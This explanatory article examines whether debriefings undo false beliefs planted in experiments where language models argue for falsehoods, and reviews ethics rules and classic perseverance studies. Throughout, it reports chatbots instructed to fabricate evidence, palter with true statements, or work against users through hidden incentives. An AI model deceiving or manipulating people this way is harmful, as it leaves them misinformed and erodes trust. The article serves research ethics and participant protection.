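# Debriefing people after experiments with deceptive AI text

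## What a debriefing is supposed to undo

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants after a study what it was for, where it deceived them, and which of the things they saw were untrue. Psychologists have long used debriefings because many experiments only work if participants don't know what is going on. Experiments on AI persuasion now use them too. In these, researchers instruct a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to argue for something false, then measure how far people's beliefs move. If the persuasion works, some participants will believe something false, at least for a few minutes. Ethics boards, the committees that review research on people (called Institutional Review Boards, or IRBs, in the United States), usually accept this on condition that participants hear the truth before they leave.

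The condition rests on the assumption that hearing the truth restores people's earlier beliefs. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested this with political misinformation in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*. They found that after an ordinary debriefing, participants often remained worse informed than people who had never seen the false material.

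### One participant's path

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, put psychology undergraduates through a fairly typical procedure. A student reads an online consent form saying that the study involves some deception and that she will be fully debriefed at the end. She answers 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rates her confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. She then chats with "an advisor" about five of those questions, for up to five minutes each. The researchers warn her that the advisor may not always be correct, but they do not tell her that it is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, or that they have assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

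After each chat, participants answered the question again and gave a new confidence rating. On the last of the five questions, which the researchers picked because participants were unsure of it, average confidence rose from 21% before the chat to 76% after it, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Some participants had an advisor that was right on the first four questions and then argued for a false answer on the fifth. It persuaded 96% of them, though there were only 24 people in this group.

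In the debriefing, the student learns that her advisor was a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong, and she gets a list of every question with its correct answer. She can leave a comment or email an experimenter with any concerns. She doesn't rate her confidence a third time, so nobody knows whether the list changed her mind. That hardly matters in this first experiment, since participants also saw the correct answer straight after each chat. In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues removed that feedback, so the closing list was the only correction participants received.

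Leaving out the third rating is normal. In *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022) reviewed 346 papers, published between 2016 and 2021, on studies that showed people misinformation, though not studies of AI. About 27% of the papers mentioned a debriefing, and only one reported measuring whether it had worked. Some of this is under-reporting. When Greene and colleagues wrote to the authors, 73% of those who replied said they had debriefed people, but only 4% said they had checked the effect.

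A third rating, taken after a correction, shows whether the correction undid the effect of the deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. One participant put the likelihood that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the theory, supplied fabricated evidence, and the rating rose to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation, in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims. Costello and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the changes in it are larger than average. Most studies stop at two ratings, which here would have missed the fall to 10.

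### Disclosure, correction and relief

The word "debriefing" covers three jobs, and a researcher can do one of them well while failing at another.

Disclosure means telling people that the researchers deceived them, how, and why. A guide from Oklahoma State University calls this "dehoaxing", or convincing deceived people that they have been deceived, and lists repairing the breach of informed consent as one of its goals. Participants need this information. In a study by Jones and colleagues, some people had an advisor that was wrong on the four opening questions. When asked whether it had made mistakes or had acted on instructions to mislead them, they gave the two explanations almost the same score, 5.7 and 5.9, so they could see that the advisor was unreliable but not why.

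Correction concerns a belief about the world, such as whether a vaccine is safe or whether the trails behind aircraft are condensation. It succeeds only if the belief returns to what it was before the experiment. Disclosure is easily mistaken for correction. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot with a hidden incentive talked with people. The debriefing gave full disclosure, revealing the incentive and the purpose of the research, but a participant could learn all of this and still think the chatbot's advice was sound.

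Relief means easing bad feelings, such as embarrassment at having been fooled, anger at the researchers, or worry caused by a frightening false claim. Psychologists know this task best from experiments that deliberately threaten people's self-worth. In a dissertation on such experiments, Miketta notes that researchers usually rely on the debriefing to remove the harm, but little is known about whether it does. The American Psychological Association's guidelines, quoted in *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021), list the three duties separately: explain the deception, take reasonable steps to correct misconceptions, and minimise any harm.

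In an experiment with 896 Americans, *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* compared no debriefing, a standard debriefing (a short, general statement that some content was false) and a specific debriefing with fact-checks and links to sources. Both debriefings left people feeling less manipulated and seeing the study as more transparent, but only the one with fact-checks significantly lowered belief in the false news. A participant can leave satisfied with how the researchers treated her and still be misinformed, and a satisfaction question at the end of a study would not reveal this.

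A debriefing has to correct what people believe, but none of its three jobs requires them to forget what they saw. *Debriefing works* reports that some participants still "remembered" events from invented news stories a week after a detailed debriefing, but mostly no longer believed the events had happened.

### How a belief outlasts its refutation

Psychologists have names for several ways in which this can go wrong.

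Belief perseverance means continuing to hold a belief after learning that its original basis was false. Suppose a manager hears that a new employee lost his last job through carelessness, and she starts to notice his typing errors and late replies. She then learns that the story was about another man with the same name, but she still thinks he is careless because she now has reasons of her own. Psychologists showed the effect with false test scores in 1975 and have since produced it with many other materials. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a common set-up. Participants read a page and a half about an invented study and two invented firefighters, which suggests that firefighters who take risks do better at their job. The researchers then tell participants that the study and the case histories were made up. Participants'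 opinions about firefighters tend not to return fully to what they were before the reading.

In the continued influence effect, people keep relying on misinformation in later reasoning even though they have read the correction and remember it. For example, someone hears that a courier lost a friend's parcel, and later that the friend never posted it. He can correctly say what happened, but when asked a month later to recommend a courier, he avoids that one. Greenspan and Loftus give the example of evidence that still affects jurors' verdicts after a judge has told them to disregard it. They treat perseverance and continued influence as two names for much the same thing, and the line between them is blurry. Roughly, perseverance is holding on to a conclusion that has lost its support, and continued influence is still using a retracted claim as a premise.

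The illusory truth effect is simpler in that people find claims more believable when they are repeated. Many people half believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains because they have heard it often, though few could name a source. This is awkward for a debriefing, since a researcher cannot refute a claim without repeating it. That is a good reason to put the refutation right beside the claim and to leave out claims the participant never saw. Greene and colleagues also advise against giving every participant the same list, but their reason is that unfamiliar items confuse people and make them distrust the debriefing.

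These effects need different remedies. A person who has built up her own reasons for believing a claim needs to hear how that happens. Someone who keeps reasoning from a retracted claim probably needs a replacement for it. Greene and colleagues recommend explaining why the claim is false and supplying the relevant facts, because only saying that it was false works less well.

### What changes when an AI system writes the text

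The firefighter story is short and every participant reads the same one, so a researcher can write a single page that rebuts it, test that page on a few people and reuse it. Researchers can't do this as easily with chatbot conversations, which differ from one participant to the next.

A debriefing first has to deal with a large number of claims. In the first three studies by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot made about 35 claims per conversation, and conversations typically lasted five to six minutes. In the second study, which used the ordinary public version of GPT-4o, an automated fact-check rated 23% of the substantive claims for the conspiracy theory as false. A participant who hears only that "some of what you read was inaccurate" has to guess which claims were false. Correcting the false claims may not be enough. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information,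 belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by 4.6 points on average. This was partly because the model misled people with true statements, which psychologists call paltering, and a list of false claims would not include those statements.

The text also differs from person to person, so nobody can prepare a debriefing sheet for all of it in advance. Each participant named their own conspiracy theory, and their description of it opened the conversation with the chatbot. The researchers later found 18 topics among the descriptions, but about 47% of the descriptions fitted none of them.

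The chatbot also argues back. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the model was instructed to persist if they steered it off topic. A participant who raises a doubt and gets a confident answer loses a reason she might later have used to reject the story. A printed debriefing can't address her particular doubts, because its writer didn't know what they were. Belief perseverance should be strongest here, since the participant has helped to build the case, but that is an inference from older experiments and needs testing.

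One advantage of AI text is that the conversation leaves a complete transcript, so researchers can know exactly what each person read, which was never true of spoken deception in a laboratory. Costello and colleagues gave the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and had it go through the false claims with the participant.

### Measuring what is left

Researchers can measure how much a debriefing undid by comparing participants' average belief ratings. In an invented example, participants rate a false claim at 50 on average, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The average rises to 64 after they read a persuasive AI text and falls to 54 after the debriefing, so 4 of the 14 added points remain.

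- Induced shift (the change from before to after the text): 64 − 50 = 14.
- Residual effect (the part of that shift still there after the debriefing): 54 − 50 = 4.
- Share reversed: (14 − 4) / 14 = 71%.

This calculation assumes that the group would have stayed at 50 without the study, but people's answers drift when they think the question over, see something in the news, or place the slider a little differently the second time. To measure this drift, researchers need an unexposed control group that answers the same question at the same times but never sees the deceptive text. Suppose this group also starts at 50 and ends at 52. The residual effect is then 54 − 52 = 2, because two of the four points would have come without the study. If the control group had fallen to 47 instead, the residual effect would be 7, half of the induced shift. Without a control group, the ratings 50, 64 and 54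 can't show whether the debriefing undid nearly all of the shift or only half of it.

Studies handle comparison groups differently. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which ran about a week after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, the comparison group debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. The story was still in the news, so beliefs about it could easily have changed on their own. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, the control group did not interact with the model and made its decisions from static information cards. Clayton and colleagues gave their control group unrelated placebo content. Costello and colleagues had no such group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something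 else. Assuming no change seems reasonable for a session of several minutes, but it would be a poor assumption for a follow-up a month later.

An average also doesn't show how a residual effect is spread across people. A mean of 54 could come from everybody scoring four points too high, or from nine people in ten returning to 50 and the tenth remaining at 90, which is much worse for that person. Researchers can use an equivalence test to judge whether a residual effect is small enough to count as none, by checking that the difference is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance.

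A debriefing can also overshoot. The chemtrails participant began at 49 and finished at 10, a residual effect of minus 39. Few people would call that a harm, because the theory is false. A similar drop would be a harm if the evidence on a claim were still open, and the experiment with 896 Americans found that the standard debriefing slightly lowered belief in true news. A debriefing therefore shouldn't aim simply to make people believe less. An older set of American Psychological Association principles, which Fresno State reproduces, made investigators responsible for detecting and correcting undesirable consequences, "including long-term effects". By that standard, investigators who plant false beliefs have to check, on the day and for some time afterwards, whether each misled participant is as they would have been without taking part.

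## What ethics rules require when a study plants a false belief

Current rules demand less than the older American Psychological Association (APA) principles did. Most require researchers to tell participants about a deception, and several require some effort to clear up the misunderstanding. None of the national rules below requires asking participants afterwards what they believe.

### Two ways through the US rules

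The main American text is the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with human subjects. The version in force in June 2026 is in *Protection of Human Subjects* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it often doesn't apply to a company that tests its own chatbot with its own money.

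The Common Rule normally requires researchers to get informed consent, which includes explaining the purposes of the research and giving people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Researchers can't do this fully when testing whether a chatbot can talk people into a false belief.

One way round this is to ask the ethics board to alter the consent procedure, or waive it, under section 46.116(f). The board has to find that:

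- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the change;
- the change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

A further condition applies only to research on identifiable data or tissue. "Minimal risk" means that any harm or discomfort from the study is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests.

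The last item in the list is the debriefing clause, although it doesn't use the word "debriefing". Northeastern University, in *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023), tells its researchers that the condition is intended to require a debriefing in deception research. Oregon State University, in *Research Involving Deception*, describes it as "a complete debriefing" and uses "whenever possible" instead of the regulation's weaker "whenever appropriate". The regulation lets the board decide what is appropriate and pertinent, so either a paragraph about the purpose of the study or a rebuttal of every false claim could satisfy it.

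Alternatively, a study may qualify for the exemption in section 46.104(d)(3), which covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a "significant adverse lasting impact", and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are an online game, puzzles solved under noise, and a decision about how to split a small sum of cash. Unless researchers record answers anonymously or collect only answers that would do no damage if they leaked, a board must carry out a limited review of the privacy arrangements.

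A study that deceives participants can qualify for this exemption only if they authorise the deception by agreeing to take part after being told that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research". An experiment like the University of Zurich's on Reddit could not qualify, because the users never agreed to take part.

Exempt studies are excused from most of the Common Rule's other requirements, including debriefing, so federal law relies on advance permission for the studies it treats as most harmless. The permission clause also fits AI persuasion experiments badly, because it concerns deception about the research. A participant can know a study's purpose, and know that its chatbot may make false claims, and still go home believing something untrue about vaccines. The exemption protects her by requiring that the intervention have no significant lasting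 impact, which somebody has to judge before the study begins.

### The Belmont Report and the professional codes

Federal departments have to apply the Common Rule consistently with the Belmont Report, a statement of principles that a US national commission published in 1979. Under its principle of beneficence, researchers must do no harm, and must maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. The commission also said that researchers may withhold information from participants only if they truly need to, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for debriefing people, when appropriate.

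A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center applies conditions of this kind to a study of attitudes. The study passes because people shade their answers to please an experimenter, research on attitudes doesn't seem to involve potential harm, and the researcher plans to debrief participants. The plan is enough even if the debriefing turns out not to work. Beneficence is harder to satisfy because it concerns what actually happens to participants. Clayton and colleagues argue that a board can approve a debriefing that still falls short of the Belmont Report, because participants leave worse off than they came if it doesn't remove the effect of the misinformation.

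The American Psychological Association's ethics code binds the association's members, so it doesn't cover many of the computer scientists who run AI persuasion experiments. Standard 8.07 allows deception only if the study's prospective value justifies it and no effective nondeceptive alternative is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

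Standard 8.08, on debriefing, requires psychologists to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions "of which the psychologists are aware". Those last words weaken the duty considerably, because a psychologist who never asks what participants believe has no misconception to correct. The older principles made investigators responsible for detecting bad consequences. In a persuasion experiment, researchers know which false belief they set out to create, and they use the second rating to measure how well they succeeded. But unless they ask a third time, after the debriefing, they don't know whether the belief survived it.

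Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2) applies to institutions funded by the three federal research agencies. Articles 3.7A and 3.7B let a research ethics board approve altered consent for research of no more than minimal risk. Researchers must then debrief participants, and let them refuse consent and withdraw their data, whenever this is possible, practicable and appropriate. Under the accompanying guidance, researchers should explain why they needed the deception and try to remove any misconceptions and restore any lost trust.

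Australia's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* allows researchers to deceive participants only if the ethics committee is satisfied that the deception doesn't increase the risk of harm, that participants will later get a full explanation of the study's real aims and the reason for the deception, and that there is no known or likely reason to think they would have refused to take part had they known everything.

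| Rule | What participants must learn | When | Can they withdraw data? | Must anyone check the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule, altered consent | Additional pertinent information, whenever appropriate | After taking part | No provision in the clause | No |
| Common Rule, exemption | That they will be unaware of, or misled about, the research | Before taking part | No provision in the clause | No |
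| Belmont Report | Whatever an adequate debriefing plan contains, when appropriate | No fixed time | No provision on deception | No |
| APA 8.07 and 8.08 | The deception; the nature, results and conclusions of the study | As early as feasible, at the latest when data collection ends | Yes | No, but psychologists must try to correct misconceptions they know of |
| TCPS 2 | The deception and the reason for it | After taking part | Yes, where possible, practicable and appropriate | No, but researchers should try to remove misconceptions |
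| Australian National Statement | The real aims or methods and the reason for the deception | After taking part | Yes, where possible and appropriate | No |

### Clauses that go beyond telling

Broadly, the rules require researchers to tell participants the truth but not to verify that they believe it, though some texts come closer to requiring verification than others. Northern Illinois University's *research deception guidelines* require a debriefing to include at least the real nature of the study, the reason for the deception and its extent, an offer to withdraw data, and "clarification of any misconceptions that have arisen as a result of the deception". The last item covers even misconceptions the researcher hasn't noticed, but it only requires a clarification, and a participant can read a good one without changing her mind.

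The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* goes further. It warns that describing the study may not remove every harmful after-effect, and gives the example of an experiment that puts people in a bad mood, where the researcher should put them in a happy one before they leave. For a planted belief, the equivalent of this duty to repair harm would be an effective correction, but the example concerns moods, and the Society doesn't explain how a researcher would know that the repair had worked.

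An American ethics board could probably already require researchers to verify that a debriefing worked. The Common Rule's approval criteria say that the research plan, when appropriate, "makes adequate provision for monitoring the data collected to ensure the safety of subjects". Boards can also demand changes before they approve a study, and they can observe the research or send someone else to do so. A board could read these powers as grounds for requiring a third belief rating and a plan for people who still believe the false claim, but nothing requires it to, and the approval criteria don't apply to exempt studies. Greene and colleagues found that few researchers verify debriefing voluntarily.

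### How the AI experiments went through review

Under a single protocol, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ethics committee deemed all four conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues exempt, the lightest form of oversight. The consent form warned people that information in the study might not be accurate, and the researchers did not hide that participants would be talking to an AI system. The exemption for benign interventions fits these experiments best. An exemption determination decides only whether a study belongs in the category, so the federal rule did not require anyone to weigh the risks against the benefits or approve a debriefing.

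The researchers gave a thorough debriefing anyway to everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory. These participants had to affirm that they had probably seen false claims, and then had a corrective conversation. Participants whose chatbot argued against the theory got a corrective conversation only in the fourth experiment, although in the first two their chatbot was also allowed to invent evidence. In the first experiment, an automated fact-check rated about 12% of that chatbot's checkable supporting claims as false. The researchers presumably thought a correction unnecessary because this second group had moved towards the truth about the conspiracy theory. Some of them may still have left believing an invented fact, and the Northern Illinois wording would cover them.

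One protocol also covered chatbots with quite different effects on belief. When arguing for a conspiracy theory, GPT-4o raised belief by 12 to 14 points in the first two experiments, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 23 points in the last. Whether a study is harmless depends partly on how persuasive the model is, so a committee that has seen only an older model's results may underestimate a newer model's effect.

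*The Hidden Puppet Master*, the study of chatbots with hidden incentives, reports approval by an ethics board but omits the institution's name to preserve anonymity. The researchers treated the study as "authorized deception", which Davis, writing on the blog of an association of research-ethics professionals, describes as subjects consenting to be deceived, as they often do in placebo trials. The consent form fell a little short of that. It told participants that "we will not describe all study details up front", that they would learn more at the end, and that they might meet mildly persuasive language, but not that the assistant might be working against their interests. In the terms of the federal exemption, they had agreed to be unaware of something but hardly to be misled. The undergraduates in the study by Jones and colleagues had a clearer warning, because their form stated that the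 study involved some deception.

Because the researchers hid the incentive until the end, they protected participants mainly by limiting the study's content. They excluded illegal activity, self-harm and other high-stakes subjects. They also gave participants contact details for the team and the board, and let them withdraw their data through Prolific, the recruitment platform. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that real manipulation on higher-stakes subjects may have larger effects than they measured.

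Google DeepMind's own Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Having outside chairs partly addresses the worry that a company is reviewing research on its own product. The Common Rule addresses the same worry by requiring review boards to have at least one member with no other tie to the institution, and by barring members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

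The DeepMind researchers also wrote, citing the Belmont Report, that inducing real harm in an experiment on people is not defensible. They kept the stakes low by inventing most of what participants had to judge. A person who leaves the study still convinced that a certain sleep supplement works can't buy it, because it doesn't exist. The policy questions, however, concerned matters of national interest in each country, so any lasting shift would be in participants' views on real issues.

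### Whether such studies are low-risk

Supporters of the light route can appeal to the definition of minimal risk. People meet false claims every day, in advertising, in the news and from chatbots that make mistakes, so a few more in a study that warns them beforehand may add little risk. Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013), in *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, found that deceptive instructions and false feedback did not harm participants' mood or their trust in psychologists, though unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter did. They concluded that researchers should reconsider the presumed risk of deception. The conspiracy experiments also support this view, since average belief ended lower than it started.

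But mood and trust are the wrong measures for a planted belief. The comparison with daily life is also weak. People undecided about a conspiracy theory don't ordinarily talk to a chatbot instructed to make the most compelling case for it, but participants in the conspiracy experiments did. Outside a laboratory, people can also look up a claim they doubt, whereas participants in the DeepMind study could not leave the browser window and so could not find out that its charities were fictitious.

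How well debriefing works seems to depend more on the topic than on the deception itself. The failures that Clayton and colleagues found with political misinformation mostly did not recur with harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. If an ethics board classes both as "attitude research" and approves the same closing paragraph for each, that paragraph will probably be adequate for the toilet myth but not for political misinformation.

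Boards have more difficulty taking into account harm to people outside the study. The approval criteria concern risks to subjects, so they don't obviously cover a participant's sister who hears the false claim from them. The Common Rule also tells boards to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, which would include someone else copying a persuasive prompt. Costello and colleagues chose to have participants write mock social media posts because they did not want to induce anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

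Much of the disagreement is about whether an ethics board should count the debriefing when it estimates a study's risk. A board that counts it is relying on the debriefing to work and should want evidence that it does. If the board doesn't count it, an experiment designed to make people more hesitant about vaccines is hard to describe as harmless. A false claim about an invented supplement can pass as low-risk either way, but one about a real vaccine or election probably can't unless someone has tested the correction on that kind of claim.

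### Leaving the debriefing out

Sommers and Miller (2013) note in *Forgoing Debriefing in Deceptive Research* that several authoritative guidelines allow investigators to skip debriefing in certain circumstances. They examine the reasons people give for skipping it: former participants may tell future ones about the deception, which spoils the pool of subjects; learning of the deception may itself be harmful or distressing; and debriefing is sometimes impracticable.

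Debriefing people after an AI experiment may distress them. Someone who has just told a chatbot that the public must rise up against chemtrails may feel foolish on learning that the chatbot was prompted to give false evidence. Debriefing may also affect later studies, because many online participants take one study after another, and someone who learns that one chatbot was instructed to deceive them will probably be warier of the next.

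Sommers and Miller accept leaving out the debriefing only when it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having been involved. Because all three conditions must hold, it is not enough that debriefing would distress participants or make the participant pool less useful for later studies. An experiment that argues for a false belief about health or politics fails at least the second condition.

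US law is more permissive than that. *Deceiving Without Debriefing*, published in *The American Journal of Bioethics* in October 2013, explains that the regulations permit deception with or without a debriefing, provided the deception is necessary and justified and the study meets the other requirements. This follows from the words "whenever appropriate" in the consent clause. The regulations determine what a board may approve, which is a separate question from what researchers owe the people they deceived.

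*Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* (2008) gives the fullest account of why researchers owe participants a debriefing. It argues that deceiving someone is on the face of it wrong, even when good reasons outweigh the wrong, and that researchers answer for it by explaining the deception and their reasons for it, and by apologizing. On this view, they owe a debriefing even when there is no false belief to correct, and a participant's embarrassment is a reason to debrief her kindly rather than to keep quiet. The account offers little help with a false belief that persists after the debriefing.

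In online studies, debriefing is often omitted without anyone deciding to omit it. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that ethics codes require a debriefing and a chance to withdraw data, but a participant can close the browser window and miss both. Costello and colleagues report that about equal shares of participants dropped out of the two arms after random assignment. That keeps the comparison between the arms fair, but it does nothing for a person who read half a dozen fabricated facts and then left. Reaching such people isn't usually impracticable, since platforms such as Prolific let researchers message participants, and a short message naming the false claims would be better than nothing.

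## False-feedback experiments: why beliefs outlast their refutation

Psychologists were debriefing people for years before many of them checked whether it worked. Miketta traces the first published use of "debriefing" in psychology to 1964, when Stanley Milgram cited it in defense of his obedience experiments. He had led volunteers to believe that they were giving another person painful electric shocks, and critics accused him of harming the volunteers. In 1977 Frederick Tesch, whom Miketta quotes, complained that researchers made their manipulations as strong as possible and then assumed that the effects stopped when participants went home. There was already evidence against that assumption. According to Greenspan and Loftus, most of the early tests, including two from 1967 and 1970, found that a standard debriefing didn't fully correct the effects of the experiment.

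### The suicide-note test

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested the debriefing itself. They asked 60 female high-school students to tell genuine suicide notes from fakes, supposedly to measure their social sensitivity and empathy. They told each student that she had done well or badly, but had chosen which at random beforehand. They then explained this to her and asked her to rate her own ability and predict how well she would do on the task in future.

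After the debriefing, students who had first heard that they succeeded still rated themselves higher than students who had first heard that they failed, and they also expected to do better. The feedback was assigned at random, so real ability should have been about the same in both groups, and after a successful debriefing the ratings should have been too.

Ross and colleagues then ran the experiment with 144 female undergraduates and added observers, who watched the performers get their feedback and overheard the debriefing. They compared an outcome debriefing, which told people that the feedback was false and assigned at random, with a process debriefing, which also explicitly discussed how an impression can persist after the evidence for it is gone. After the outcome debriefing, performers and observers both kept much of their first impression of the performer's ability. The process debriefing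 generally removed the performers' mistaken views of themselves.

The observers are the participants who most resemble readers of a misleading AI text. They received no score of their own and only took in false information about something other than themselves.

### Two invented firefighters

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, used the firefighter story to test whether a general theory about the world would survive in the same way as a narrow belief based on an odd test score. They wanted to know if it would survive even when the evidence for it had been very weak from the start. Sixty Stanford undergraduates read about one successful and one failed firefighter, along with each man's choices in five dilemmas between a risky and a cautious option. In half the booklets the successful man was the risk-taker, and in the other half he was the cautious one.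 Participants then wrote a page explaining the link they had found between risk and success.

Two thirds of them next read in a debriefing that the researchers had invented key information in the cases, that other participants had received the opposite version, and that the researchers didn't know whether risk-takers make better firefighters. Everybody then anonymously estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives a score that is positive for people who think risk-taking helps and negative for people who think it hurts. Ten more students, the control group, answered the same questions without reading about which firefighter had succeeded.

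Without a debriefing, students who read the pro-risk version averaged 52 and those who read the pro-caution version averaged −14. After the debriefing, the averages were 36 and −1. The control group averaged about 26, so students had a mild belief in risk-taking to begin with. Measured against that group, about 40% of the shift towards risk and about two thirds of the shift towards caution remained after the debriefing.

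Anderson and colleagues write that the theories survived "virtually intact", which overstates their result, because the gap between the two versions shrank from 66 points to 37. This drop was not statistically significant on their combined measure, but with only ten people in each undebriefed group, the test could easily have missed a real improvement. It is clearer that the two debriefed groups still disagreed strongly. Both had learned that their evidence was worthless, and risk-taking can't be both better and worse for firefighters than the students had originally thought.

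Confusion doesn't explain this. In conversations at the end of the study, every participant could describe the debriefing accurately, so all of them would have passed a comprehension check. Nobody suspected that the debriefing was another trick. They thought the relationship they had studied happened to be the true one. One participant with the pro-risk version warned the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody could be made to believe the opposite.

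Anderson and colleagues also point out that holding on to such a belief can be reasonable. A student who reads about the risk-taking firefighter may think for the first time about what it takes to get someone out of a burning building. Her thought may be sound even though the case was invented, and a debriefing about the case gives her no reason to drop it. This defence works for an individual but not for the whole group, because the researchers could just as easily have led the same student to the opposite theory.

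### Reasons that stand on their own

That student's thought about the burning building also illustrates the leading explanation of the effect. When people learn of a surprising relationship, they look for a cause, and the cause they find doesn't depend on the original evidence. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a scientist who sees fossils suggesting that early humans lived in some region and works out why they might have. If the fossils turn out to be fake, the reasons for living there (say, water and game) still hold, so the scientist still thinks it likely that early humans did.

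They tested this with 60 more students, in six groups of ten, by varying whether participants wrote an explanation. Some explained the link between risk and success before being debriefed, some were debriefed without explaining anything, and some answered without doing either. The table shows the difference between the average answers of people who read the pro-risk version and people who read the pro-caution version. A completely effective debriefing would reduce this difference to zero.

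| Measure of belief | Not yet debriefed | Debriefed after writing an explanation | Debriefed, no explanation written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risky choices, successful minus failed firefighters (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same for five new dilemmas (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (each group can score from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

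Among people who had written an explanation, between 67% and 84% of the difference remained, depending on the measure, compared with between 15% and 48% among people who hadn't. So beliefs can persist without a written explanation, but writing one made them considerably more persistent. The undebriefed students hadn't written explanations, so if writing strengthened the belief before the debriefing, the comparison understates the debriefing's effect a little.

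In the study of 70 students, beliefs persisted more in those who had written a general reason, such as that a good firefighter must be willing to take risks to save lives, than in those who had only restated how the two cases differed. This is what one would expect if beliefs persist because of the reason rather than the effort of writing.

Fleming and Arrowood (1979) tried the reverse, making it harder for people to come up with explanations. As Miketta describes their experiment, participants received false feedback, and some then had to count backwards from 200 in threes before learning that it was false. These participants held on to the feedback less than the others did. Asking people to explain their performance made the feedback persist more than just giving them time to think did, and the more reasons a person produced, the more it persisted. The distraction result fits the explanation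 theory, but counting backwards may also have kept participants from taking in the feedback, which would weaken its effect whether or not they tried to explain it.

In a 1997 experiment by Davies that Miketta reviews, researchers discredited an outcome after people had either come up with their own explanations for it or read explanations written for them. Those who came up with their own held on to their belief in the outcome more, even when other people had rated the written explanations as especially convincing.

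### Denials that repeat the claim

In *The transparency of denial*, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) proposed instead that denying an idea keeps it in mind, where it continues to influence judgment. To test this, they told people before the feedback that it would be false. The feedback still affected how people judged ability afterwards, even though someone who knows from the outset that a score is meaningless has little reason to explain it.

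A 1978 experiment by Carroll points the same way. After a retraction, people who had only imagined an outcome found it as hard to let go of as people who had explained it. So perhaps an idea only needs to come easily to mind to persist, and explaining it is one way to make that happen.

Johnson and Seifert (1994) found evidence that having an idea in mind is not enough to make it persist. In their experiment, information that gave a cause for an event persisted after its retraction, but information that was merely presented did not. Reasons therefore seem to matter more than repetition, at least in stories about events, though both could play a part because a recently made explanation also comes easily to mind.

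The two theories imply different debriefings. If repetition makes false beliefs persist, the debriefing should mention each false claim once, briefly. If explanations make them persist, a brief denial will leave the reasons untouched, and the debriefing should offer reasons for the opposite view. Anderson and colleagues suggested asking participants to think of some themselves. In a 2010 study that Miketta discusses, Nestler found that thinking of a few reasons for the opposite outcome weakened the original belief, but being asked for many did not, apparently because people who struggle to find more reasons take this as a sign that the case for the opposite outcome is weak.

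### Pride, feeling and trust

Other psychologists explain perseverance by people's wish to have been right or to keep a flattering view of themselves. These motives can't fully explain it, because people hold on to bad feedback as well as good, and the observers in the suicide-note study had only the performer's pride to protect. But they may contribute. Guenther and Alicke (2008) found that after failure feedback was retracted, performers held on to the bad impression less than observers did, while after success feedback was retracted, the two groups didn't differ.

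Feelings may also persist after the beliefs that produced them are gone. Sherman and Kim (2002) showed people Chinese characters with invented pleasant or unpleasant meanings, then told them the true, neutral ones. Participants remembered the true meanings but still preferred the characters first paired with pleasant meanings. A participant in an AI experiment could likewise accept that a story about a vaccine was false, answer every factual question correctly and still feel uneasy about the vaccine, which a belief rating would probably not detect.

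The simplest explanation is that participants distrust the researcher, who has just admitted to telling them a falsehood and now asks to be believed. Miketta cites several researchers who think it isn't illogical for a participant in that position not to switch to the new story. Distrust doesn't fit the firefighter experiments, where participants said they believed the debriefing. It may matter more when the false claim touches a topic on which people already distrust scientists.

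### Whether the early debriefings left something out

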